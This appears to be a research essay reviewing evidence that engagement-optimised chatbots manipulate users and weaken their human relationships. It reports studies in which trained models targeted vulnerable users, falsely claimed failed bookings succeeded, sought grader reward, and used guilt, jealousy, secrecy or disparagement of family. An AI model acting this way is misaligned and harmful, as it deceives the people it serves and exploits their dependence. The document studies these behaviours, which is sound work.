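A chatbot's behaviour can also change during a conversation, without further training. It writes each reply in response to the whole exchange so far, including its own earlier replies. Yao (2026) argues in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* that this creates a loop in which the system guesses what the user wants beyond the literal words, the guess shapes its reply, and the reply becomes part of the evidence for the next guess. If a user starts complaining about her husband and the chatbot calls him dismissive, the conversation may contain a dozen such remarks two hours later. A reply that took the husband's side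 would then be inconsistent with the chatbot's earlier ones.

Yao supports the account with an imagined scene about an unfinished report rather than data. *The Assistant Axis* reports measurements from conversations of up to 15 turns, in which AI models played users talking to three chatbots. The chatbots stayed close to the assistant character during coding and writing tasks but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

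The user's latest message predicted well how far the next reply would be from the assistant character, but it predicted the change since the previous reply much less well. This suggests that the chatbots were mostly responding to what the user had just written, rather than building up momentum as Yao's account implies. A user who stopped discussing her marriage and asked about her tax return might get the ordinary assistant back at once. But people in distress often stay on the subject, and earlier replies influence what they write next.

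Simulated users may also exaggerate the drift. In the *PRISM-X* (2026) experiments, AI models playing users flattered the chatbot more than real people did and sought more of a relationship with it from the start.

Drift towards intimacy leads mainly to substitution. It could lead to sabotage if the chatbot took on a possessive character, but a chatbot that leaves the assistant character won't necessarily become possessive. *The Assistant Axis* places "angel" and "demon" about equally far from the assistant, but only the demon role made harmful answers much more common. Drift also ends with the conversation unless the system carries something over into the next one.

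Training could make the effects of drift permanent. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and found that conversations tended to continue for much longer after romantic messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were going to talk for hours anyway may have been more likely to turn to romance. Either way, a scoring model trained to predict long conversations would score romantic replies higher. Irvine and colleagues planned to keep retraining both their chatbot and their scoring model on users' latest conversations, so habits that first appeared through drift could become part of the next version.

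### What has to be true for isolation to emerge

Long-horizon training can lead to sabotage only if five conditions hold together. The horizon must be long enough, the training must connect a reply with its delayed effects, the chatbot must sometimes give replies that undermine the user's ties, it must have some information about those ties, and no penalty may cancel the gain. The other routes do not require all five conditions.

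The incentive for isolating behaviour depends on the longest period over which the company measures engagement at any stage, including in its own tests. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) lists emotional dependence and the social displacement that goes with it as risks that appear only under sustained use. Training or testing on single sessions would therefore create little incentive to cause them, and would also fail to detect them.

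**Credit assignment** is the problem of working out which earlier action led to a later reward. In the invented model, one undermining reply lowers the reward by 0.5 today and raises the average daily reward by 0.1 afterwards. If daily rewards vary between users with a standard deviation of 1, a company comparing two groups would need about 64 users in each to have a good chance of detecting the initial drop, and about 1,600 in each to detect the later gain. Chai's tests were easily large enough for that, but they compared whole versions of a chatbot. A learning algorithm has to identify which of the thousands of replies a user read in a month made her come back.

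Companies often avoid the problem by rewarding something that happens sooner. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) explains how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, did this. The ideal goal in the paper is a discounted sum of users' future return visits, like the reward in the invented model. But return visits are rare, delayed and hard to attribute to any one recommendation, so Pinterest rewards early signs that a user will come back, such as saving an image. Meta chose to reward heart emojis partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week later.

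A substitute reward of this kind can protect friendships less, because it removes the delay between undermining a friendship and being rewarded for it. Suppose a company finds that users who confide in its chatbot tend to return, and starts rewarding the chatbot whenever a user confides in it. Hinting that a user's sister never listens might lead the user to confide within minutes. Sabotaging that relationship would then earn immediate reward, even at γ = 0.

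Training can only reinforce replies that the chatbot sometimes produces. Suppose one reply in ten is undermining and the scoring model always scores such replies highest. A system that generates four replies and sends the highest-scoring one will then send an undermining reply 34% of the time. If only one reply in 10,000 is undermining, it will do so 0.04% of the time. The formula from Shapira and colleagues also implies that training barely reinforces very rare behaviour, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. Jealous characters in the training text therefore matter even if imitation alone would seldom produce jealous replies, because they give the optimizer something to amplify.

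The chatbot in the invented model stops undermining the user's ties once they are weak. If it couldn't detect this and kept undermining them every day, losing 0.5 each time, the value at γ = 0.9 would be about 9.7, less than the 10 for staying neutral. But lacking this information wouldn't fully prevent the behaviour, because undermining for the first six days and then stopping would be worth about 11.1, and the chatbot would only need to count the days.

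Current systems may be poor at noticing such changes. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on months of simulated conversation in which life events altered what a user wanted. All of them chose the outdated preference more often than chance errors would explain. Friendships are different from preferences, but a chatbot that misses the significance of a new job could also miss that of a lost friend. A chatbot needs no such information to flatter users, because training rewards flattery whether or not they have friends.

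**Offsetting penalties.** The most natural penalty is that people leave. If each undermining reply also has a 0.1 chance of losing the user for good, undermining never raises the total reward, however long the horizon. A user with strong ties yields a reward of 1 a day. Weakening her ties adds 1 a day and losing her removes 1 a day, so equal chances of each cancel out, leaving only the immediate loss of 0.5. At γ = 0.9, undermining no longer raises the discounted total once the chance of losing her exceeds about 4.4%.

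A developer can add a penalty too. At γ = 0.9, deducting more than 0.4 for each undermining reply would be enough, if the scoring system could detect such replies. Meta combined its emoji reward with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and either could in principle supply the penalty. But a safety model trained to catch dangerous instructions might not penalise a sympathetic remark about a selfish sister.

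A company can also miss the penalty by measuring the wrong thing. Suppose undermining replies drive users away at the rate that makes such replies unprofitable. After a month, about half the users have left, and nearly all who remain have weak ties and bring in 2 a day. Total engagement is no higher than it would have been with a neutral chatbot. But engagement per active user has almost doubled, so a company that tracked that figure instead might keep the undermining version.

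## What training experiments and product testing have shown

Calculations with invented rewards can show when training would favour isolating behaviour, but not whether this happens in a real language model. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the first direct test of a broader idea, that training a chatbot to please its users can teach it to manipulate them. In the test, other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies.

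### Training on simulated approval

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose safety training already made it behave well in nearly all their tests. They placed it in four kinds of conversation. In the therapy conversations, a user described a problem such as gambling or drinking and wanted to continue. In the booking conversations, the chatbot tried to buy a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. In the third kind, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and in the fourth, they asked politically loaded questions. The researchers used about 128,000 different openings and trained the chatbot over only one or two replies in each conversation.

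After each round of conversations, the researchers used the simulated users' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, to select the top and bottom sixteenths. They treated a place in the top group as a thumbs-up and a place in the bottom group as a thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot towards the first group and away from the second, and repeated the process. The reward was based on approval, not on time spent or return visits.

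Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about taking medication from work and selling it to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. In the booking conversations, it learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after the same training.

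The researchers built part of this result into the experiment by instructing the simulated therapy users to approve of encouragement, so it can't show how many real people would reward it. But it shows that training can make such replies more common even when the starting model seldom produces them.

### Learning to target 2% of users

Many real people would rate a therapist badly for encouraging them to drink, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into a vulnerable group, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and a larger group, who preferred good advice. The chatbot saw notes on each user's background and character, which suggested that the vulnerable users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice.

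Training can reward harmful encouragement even if only a small minority of users rate it highly. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2% of users are vulnerable, and that such encouragement raises their ratings by 3 points and lowers everyone else's by 3. Encouraging everybody changes the average rating by 0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 3 = −2.88, so training would eliminate the behavior. Encouraging only the vulnerable users raises the average by 0.02 × 3 = 0.06. The gain is tiny, but the other 98% of users don't offset it with low ratings because they never see those replies.

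A chatbot can learn to identify vulnerable users by an arbitrary cue. In one follow-up experiment, half the users were vulnerable and differed from the rest only in liking red rather than blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster from this cue than it had from notes about gullibility. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to distinguish them by what they wrote next. It eventually behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

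Social isolation was one of the twelve therapy topics, alongside smoking, theft and violence. But the researchers scored the therapy replies for harm in general, and the simulated users had no friendships that could strengthen or weaken. The experiment therefore measured manipulation, not whether the chatbot displaced human relationships.

### How the attempted fixes fared

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. It improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language, but those tests were poor at detecting the problem. A chatbot that had learned to target 2% of users scored about the same on them as the original model.

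The second remedy was a filter: another language model read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training, whatever rating the user had given. The researchers tried several versions of the filter, which often helped, but none worked best in every case. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter had been told to look for deception but often missed this subtler kind.

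### Competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models on the preferences of an audience instead of an individual user. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people with different personalities compared two messages at a time. One training method taught the model to imitate whichever message the majority preferred. A second method also taught it to predict what audience members thought of both messages. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after training with the second method.

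| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

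The figures rise in nine of the ten pairs, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception is Llama's posts, which improved. The largest relative increase was 189%, for disinformation in Qwen's posts, but more than 95% of those posts still contained none.

It is less clear that the harmful messages were what won over the audience. With the simpler training method, Qwen misrepresented products more often (1.43% of pitches, up from 0.91%), yet its pitches beat the untrained model's only 50.08% of the time. Training may have produced some harm that won no extra customers. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so the gains in appeal were not confined to simulated audiences.

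El and Zou's experiments support the broad claim that optimizing for approval can increase harms that nobody asked for, such as misleading advertising. But their audiences read single messages and had no continuing relationship with the model, so the experiments could not test whether people would become dependent on it.

### Whether training makes models look for reward

Some models learn to predict what their grader, the process that scores them, is likely to favour, and act on that prediction. Researchers call this reward-seeking. Ordinary training can only reinforce isolating replies that a chatbot already gives sometimes, but if a reward-seeking chatbot predicted that its grader would favour long conversations, it might try tactics that training had never rewarded.

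In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise.

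| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when grader favoured completion | Broke the promise when grader favoured honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 points to 78. On a set of 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader's supposed preferences in coding style. The trend was uneven across the tests, and the tasks tested coding and honesty, not friendly conversation. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training but rely on simpler habits in ordinary chat.

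The effect may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a blog post by vigji (2026), describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. One possible explanation comes from *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied, because working out what the grader favours can help on all of them, unlike a habit that works on only one.

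Other researchers are trying to predict how any trait spreads during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports tests of it on several models and training methods. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics, in which a behaviour's spread depends on how common it is at the start and how much reward it brings. Beam's developers fitted the equation to a single training run, then used it to predict reward gains across 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79.

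Beam's developers also used such predictions to suppress unwanted formatting. Before training, a company that makes companion chatbots could in principle measure how often its chatbot disparages users' friends and how highly those replies score, and so learn early if training is likely to make the habit more common.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered people, but it also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and it could have done all three with a user who was furious with her husband.

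The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, involving memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each of the other changes had looked beneficial by itself. Because the company combined them all, it's unclear how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings.

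Product tests can miss sycophancy, as OpenAI's did with one model update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's release checks didn't test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the users' response. Those checks also didn't yet include its research on emotional reliance.

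In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people enjoy today and regret next week. But if a company treats continued use as a sign of satisfaction, the longer horizon could reward a chatbot for sabotaging users' other relationships.

### Tuning characters at Chai and Meta

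OpenAI was trying to make a general assistant more helpful. Chai Research and Meta have published accounts of tuning chat characters specifically to increase engagement.

Chai's method of sending the highest-scoring of several replies lengthened average conversations by up to 70%. Irvine and colleagues report that it also raised user retention by more than 30%. Chai could train the scoring model on whether users answered, how many stars they gave a reply, or whether they asked for a different one. Training the scoring model on more conversations made it markedly better at prolonging new ones.

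*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examined use of an earlier chatbot, Zo, and found that people who had very long sessions tended to have fewer of them, while the most frequent visitors had shorter ones. The two groups may have wanted different things from Zo, but a company that rewarded only session length could lose the regular visitors it most wanted to keep.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the model behind user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. Eight came after the public launch in July 2024, and Meta compared each with the model then in use by randomly assigning users to one or the other for seven days. It tracked breadth, which is how regularly people used the characters during the week, and depth, which is how much active users used them. Seven of the eight versions improved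 on the previous model. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Tracking both guards against keeping a version that raises depth only by driving casual users away.

Meta's training optimised only one reply ahead. The main reward came from a model that predicted which of two replies would be more engaging to trained reviewers. Meta also chose training examples partly by how likely a user was to answer within ten minutes. In the invented model, neither that training nor a seven-day test would favour undermining a user's friendships, but a 30-day test, the length of Chai's, would.

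Many of Meta's gains came from harmless features. Letting characters make pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7%, and a later version that also offered pictures unprompted and included other changes added another 2.1%. Companies have many ways to hold people's attention without interfering with their friendships.

Version 12 was a failure. The scoring model trained on users' conversations rated its replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Training had exploited errors in the scoring model, and the characters had started overusing emoji. Nie and colleagues now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning. They caught the problem because engagement stalled, so the same check would have missed a version that isolated users while raising engagement.

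Meta's style checks would also have missed changes in what the characters said about users' other relationships. The twelve response characteristics that Nie and colleagues tracked across versions covered only refusals, formatting, tone and quality. Meta counted a preachy tone as a fault and cut it by about 31%. Most users probably welcomed that, but a character that suggests calling a friend instead of chatting until two in the morning might also sound preachy.

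### How close the evidence comes to sabotage

Optimizing a chatbot for feedback can produce targeted manipulation, at least of simulated users. None of these experiments or product tests shows that training for retention makes a chatbot sabotage its users' relationships with other people.

The nearest experimental parallel is the set of conversations in which Williams and colleagues' users were unsure about trying something harmful. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Their choice then affected how they rated the rest of the conversation, so the reward ran through a change in the user's life:

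reply → user's action → later rating

To sabotage a user's friendships, a chatbot would need the same kind of chain of replies. But the chain in this experiment was only two replies long, and the researchers had programmed the harmful choice to turn out well for the user, which they admit is unrealistic. The result also does not show the chatbot accepting a worse rating now for a better one later.

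A few of the chatbot's written explanations sound closer to an abuser's. The researchers asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasons before replying. With a simulated man addicted to methamphetamine, it wrote of validating his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". It planned "a strong and dependent relationship" with a woman tempted by a handbag that cost more than her rent, and told her not to let her partner's concerns hold her back. It told another simulated user that his marriage was probably holding him back.

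These are single transcripts, and the instructions told the chatbot to keep looking for a deeper motive until it found one. Its training had never rewarded return visits, so its talk of keeping patients was probably imitation. In the handbag case, the user's partner stood in the way of the purchase, and dismissing his concerns was a way to please her in that reply.

Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps. The training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harmful behaviour than training over one or two steps. They suspected their method was too weak for longer conversations, so the attempt is poor evidence for or against long-horizon sabotage.

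Researchers could answer part of the question without training a model. Chai released 50 million partial conversations, each labelled with how many more messages the user sent. Researchers could check whether users send more messages after a character criticises their friends than after it says something kind about them. They would need to account for what the user had just said, since someone complaining about a friend may have a lot more to say regardless of the reply.

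## Which isolating tactics chatbots have been seen to use

Commercial chatbots have sent messages that fit each of the six isolating tactics, but the evidence is much better for some tactics than for others. A large audit found that several companion apps try to make users feel guilty about saying goodbye. The claim that a chatbot urged someone to hide things from his family rests almost entirely on a lawsuit.

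| Tactic | Best evidence | How well documented |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt-tripping departure | Audit and experiments | Well documented |
| Guilt-tripping contact with other people | Interviews and diaries | A few cases |
| Monopolising time | Interviews and diaries | Coaxing is common in one small study; a few cases of competing with people |
| Claiming exclusive understanding | Diaries, benchmarks, lawsuits | A few cases |
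| Disparaging outsiders | Chat logs, lawsuits | Well documented when users ask for a verdict; otherwise mostly alleged |
| Urging secrecy | One lawsuit | Alleged |
| Controlling information | Chat logs, lawsuits | Confirming false beliefs is well documented; blocking other sources is absent |

### Guilt at the goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp tested six apps by saying goodbye to their chatbots 1,200 times. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot in each conversation before sending a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers read the replies and marked those that put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

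In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness service run as a public benefit corporation, and none of its 200 replies was manipulative. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied that the chatbot would suffer. About 50 described holding the user back, for instance by the arm.

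De Freitas and colleagues think the contrast with Flourish suggests that an app's purpose affects how it handles farewells. The order of the other five apps fits that explanation less well. Chai, which has published experiments on choosing replies that keep users talking, had the lowest rate of the five. However, the researchers reached Chai's chatbots through a programming interface, where they may not behave exactly as they do in the app. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random, so some of the clingy replies may come from how those characters were written.

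To test whether the pressure works, the researchers built a companion, Jessie, on GPT-4, and 1,161 US adults talked to it for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a farewell and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones taken from the apps. They could leave immediately or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined getting one of these replies from an app they used and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

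| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Teaser: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

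Curiosity explained much of the teaser's effect, and anger led people to send more messages, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed longer after the manipulative replies. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the participant said again that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too."

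The replies that sound most like an abusive partner's were a poor way to keep customers. "I exist solely for you" kept people 26 seconds longer than the neutral reply but made them much more likely to want to quit the app. The teaser kept them 82 seconds longer and had no measurable drawback. On these figures, a company that chose replies by whether users came back the next month would drop the guilt-inducing ones and keep the teaser, which has nothing to do with users' friends.

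But the participants had chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes, and guilt may work better on someone who has confided in a companion for a year. One participant on Reddit compared the farewell to an ex-girlfriend's threat of suicide if he left her.

The audit measured how apps respond when a user leaves, but not whether they respond differently when the user is going to see a friend. Researchers could test this by telling half the chatbots "I'm off to see my sister" and the other half "I'm off to bed". Many people also leave without saying goodbye. In three collections of chat logs that De Freitas and colleagues examined, 12% to 23% of conversations contained a farewell, although the share was higher in long ones.

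### Jealousy of other people

The evidence that companions object to particular people comes mainly from a September 2026 study by Chen and Hiniker. They interviewed 16 young adults for about an hour each. Participants could then keep a diary on an online board with 13 prompts, such as a bedtime conversation or a memorable thing they had done with their companion. Thirteen of them added screenshots from their chat histories. The 16 participants had used 14 services between them, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek as well as companion apps.

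One woman told her Character.AI companion that she had a boyfriend. It asked, "Oh, why do you have another man?" She started calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend", and it reacted slightly better. When she travelled to his city, the companion sent notifications to her phone asking where she was and why she was with a person instead of with it. One read "I could be better." She disliked the messages and kept seeing her boyfriend, but was still in the relationship with the companion at the time of the study.

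The companion that threatened suicide had also tried to control what its user did. When she said she was going to a party in a dress, it told her to change because she would attract attention. Abused women describe similar behavior, although the book character the companion was based on may also explain it. The user broke up with the companion and was afterwards afraid to try another relationship with an AI.

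Some of the jealousy was about fictional people. In one role-play, a companion played a professor and the user played a student in his class. He became fixated on the male student sitting next to her, and she had to explain herself repeatedly, although no real friendship was at stake.

Quarrels can also make money for the company. Another woman's companion would block her angrily after an argument, and winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker suggest this could lead to manipulative monetisation. Interviews with users can't show whether the company designed the quarrels to sell messages or profited from them without intending to.

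### Monopolising time

Chen and Hiniker's participants said their companions ended each reply with a question. One man told his companion that its words had made him feel better, which could have been a natural place to stop. It asked him to describe the feeling, offered to "sweet-talk" him for a while, and said it had all the time in the world for him. Coaxing users to keep talking takes up time they might have spent with other people, but ordinary assistants and interested friends also ask follow-up questions.

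A few companion chatbots went further and treated the rest of the user's life as competition. One student wrote that he was tired of studying and asked his companion how it was doing. It said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when he got busy or his life improved. He stopped talking about his studies and asked what was worrying it.

Others encouraged their users to go out. When the same student left for school, his companion told him to enjoy his day and report back in the evening. Another participant worried that she would be single for ever. Her companion, the one that later agreed she should talk to people, told her she would meet many "cool people" and added, "and you have me." She said that last phrase changed how she saw the companion, from a tool to something more like a person. The advice was good but still made her more attached to the chatbot, which was substituting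 for human ties without sabotaging them.

### Claiming exclusive understanding

The parents of one participant in Chen and Hiniker's study did not want her to go to a concert. Her chatbot companion said they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. It promised to stay by her side even if nobody else understood her, and to create memories that belonged only to the two of them. Each statement is mild, and a caring relative might have made the first, but together they set the companion apart from everyone else in her life.

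Another companion claimed to have a past like its user's. When the user, who is autistic, complained that his family didn't understand him, it answered that its own family had seemed to hate its autism too. The abused women whom Lesiak and Gelsthorpe interviewed described a similar bond with their partners, but the chatbot's past was certainly made up. The user said that talking to it helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid.

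Researchers use benchmarks to compare models directly on the same test. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) took 53 Reddit posts in which people described close relationships with chatbots and identified 31 behaviours, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. They had three language models write 368 messages expressing these behaviours. Four models then answered each message once, and a fifth, Qwen-3, graded the answers.

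Google's Gemma-3, Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 all encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries. Gemma-3 encouraged it most and Phi-4 least. In response to a message saying the chatbot was the only one who truly understood the user, Gemma-3 thanked the user and said it was "here", while Claude encouraged them to nurture their relationships with people. But when users revealed vulnerabilities such as grief or loneliness, Claude set about as few boundaries as Gemma-3, and o3-mini set more.

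Kaffee and colleagues also looked for isolation, which they defined as presenting the AI as better than human company. It was the rarest of the four traits they counted as encouraging companionship, and Qwen-3 usually rated it low or medium when it appeared. It appeared most often in replies to messages about intimacy or vulnerability, where it could do the most harm.

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user keeps pushing, which a single message can't show. In 800 conversations of up to 12 turns, Claude Sonnet 4 played four invented users, including a lonely student and a recent widower. In some conversations the user became steadily more attached to the chatbot, treated it more like a person, or handed over more decisions to it. In others the user did all three, and in a control condition, none. Two AI judges scored each reply from 0, for setting a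 boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the user.

| Maker | Models tested | Average score, all conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.14, 0.26 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-nano, GPT-5 | 0.39, 0.40 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.80, 0.82 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast, an older fast Grok | 0.82, 0.99 |

These are the main judge's scores. Models from the same company scored similarly whatever their size, and Singh and colleagues say this suggests that the differences come from the later stages of training. When the user escalated in all three ways, six of the eight models encouraged the attachment significantly more than in the control condition. The other two were Claude models. In one of the conversations about decisions, Grok 4.1 Fast told the user to "come to me first", saying that it was always available and that this would save time "vs.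 chasing opinions."

The main judge was the same Claude model that played the users. The second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order, but its highest score was 2.4 times its lowest, compared with 7.1 times for the main judge. By GPT-5.2's scores, only four models became significantly more encouraging under combined pressure. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the size of the differences. The judges also agreed poorly on whether a reply endorsed the chatbot as a substitute for people, which is the item closest to isolation.

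### Disparaging outsiders

Chatbots often criticise people they know only from a user's description. The best evidence of this outside experiments comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models classified and summarised the conversations so that no researcher had to read private chats. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

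Researchers looked for signs of "disempowerment" in conversations with Claude, meaning that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. In one group of conversations, about romantic relationships, Claude called partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "gaslighting" and gave instructions such as "you must leave" and "block them". Some users seemed to end relationships because of what Claude said.

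The users nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong" or "is this manipulation", and seldom argued with the answer. A chatbot that takes the user's side after hearing only that side will often be unfair to the absent person, but it will sometimes be right. A woman whose partner hides her car keys, for example, needs someone to tell her that this is abuse. A transcript alone may not show whether a harsh judgement is isolating a user from a good partner or helping them leave a dangerous one.

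Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could seriously distort a user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily at that rate. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds were much more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. These figures don't measure isolation alone, since the categories also cover flattery, invented facts and ready-made text messages.

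In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe risks received more thumbs-up than average. Given this pattern, training on user approval would reinforce one-sided verdicts.

Claude did not always isolate users from other people. In one group of conversations, users consulted it compulsively, even about whether to eat or shower first. Some said their families would be no help, and some avoided other sources of support that Claude had recommended. From the users' messages alone, it would look as if Claude had taught them to distrust everyone else.

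### What the lawsuits allege

In the most serious allegations, chatbots criticised or displaced a user's family without being asked to judge them. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint quotes ChatGPT telling him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", whereas ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. The message belittles his relationship with his brother and presents ChatGPT as understanding him better than anyone else does.

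Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old in Texas, died by suicide in July 2025. According to his family's complaint, he had told ChatGPT nothing that suggested a bad relationship with them. When he was avoiding calling his mother on her birthday, it told him that he didn't owe anyone his presence just because of a date on the calendar. Hannah Madden, from North Carolina, first used ChatGPT for work and later asked it about spirituality. She is suing on her own behalf and alleges that it told her that her friends and family were "spirit-constructed energies" and offered her a ritual to cut her ties with her parents. Both suits were filed in November 2025 and concern GPT-4o, whose sycophantic update OpenAI had withdrawn that spring.

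The suits against Character.AI began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, her complaint alleges that a chatbot he had become romantically attached to encouraged him to kill himself. In a Texas suit filed that December, the parents of a 17-year-old alleged that when he complained about limits on his screen time, a character expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. The alleged reply is an extreme form of disparaging outsiders, directed at the people who were trying to reduce his use of the app.

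Character.AI expressed sorrow over Setzer's death and pointed to new safety features. It argued in court that its chatbots' output is speech protected by the US Constitution, but in May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead. The company stopped open-ended chats for under-18s later that year. In January 2026, it and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will decide whether those allegations are true.

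OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and denied causing Raine's. In its reply to his parents' suit, it said he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The two sides could both be quoting his conversations accurately, because they ran for months.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new complaints against the company from two days in October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states cite ChatGPT's flattery and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to increase engagement and build dependency. California's courts are handling many of the private suits in a single proceeding, which the new private cases in San Francisco are likely to join. OpenAI replied to the states that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental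 controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

### Secrecy

Raine's case is the clearest in which a chatbot allegedly urged secrecy. Singh and colleagues write that, according to an analysis of his transcripts, ChatGPT advised him not to tell his family about his plans. According to the complaint, he also wanted to leave a sign of those plans so that someone would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to. If these accounts are accurate, the advice kept his family from helping him, regardless of why ChatGPT gave it.

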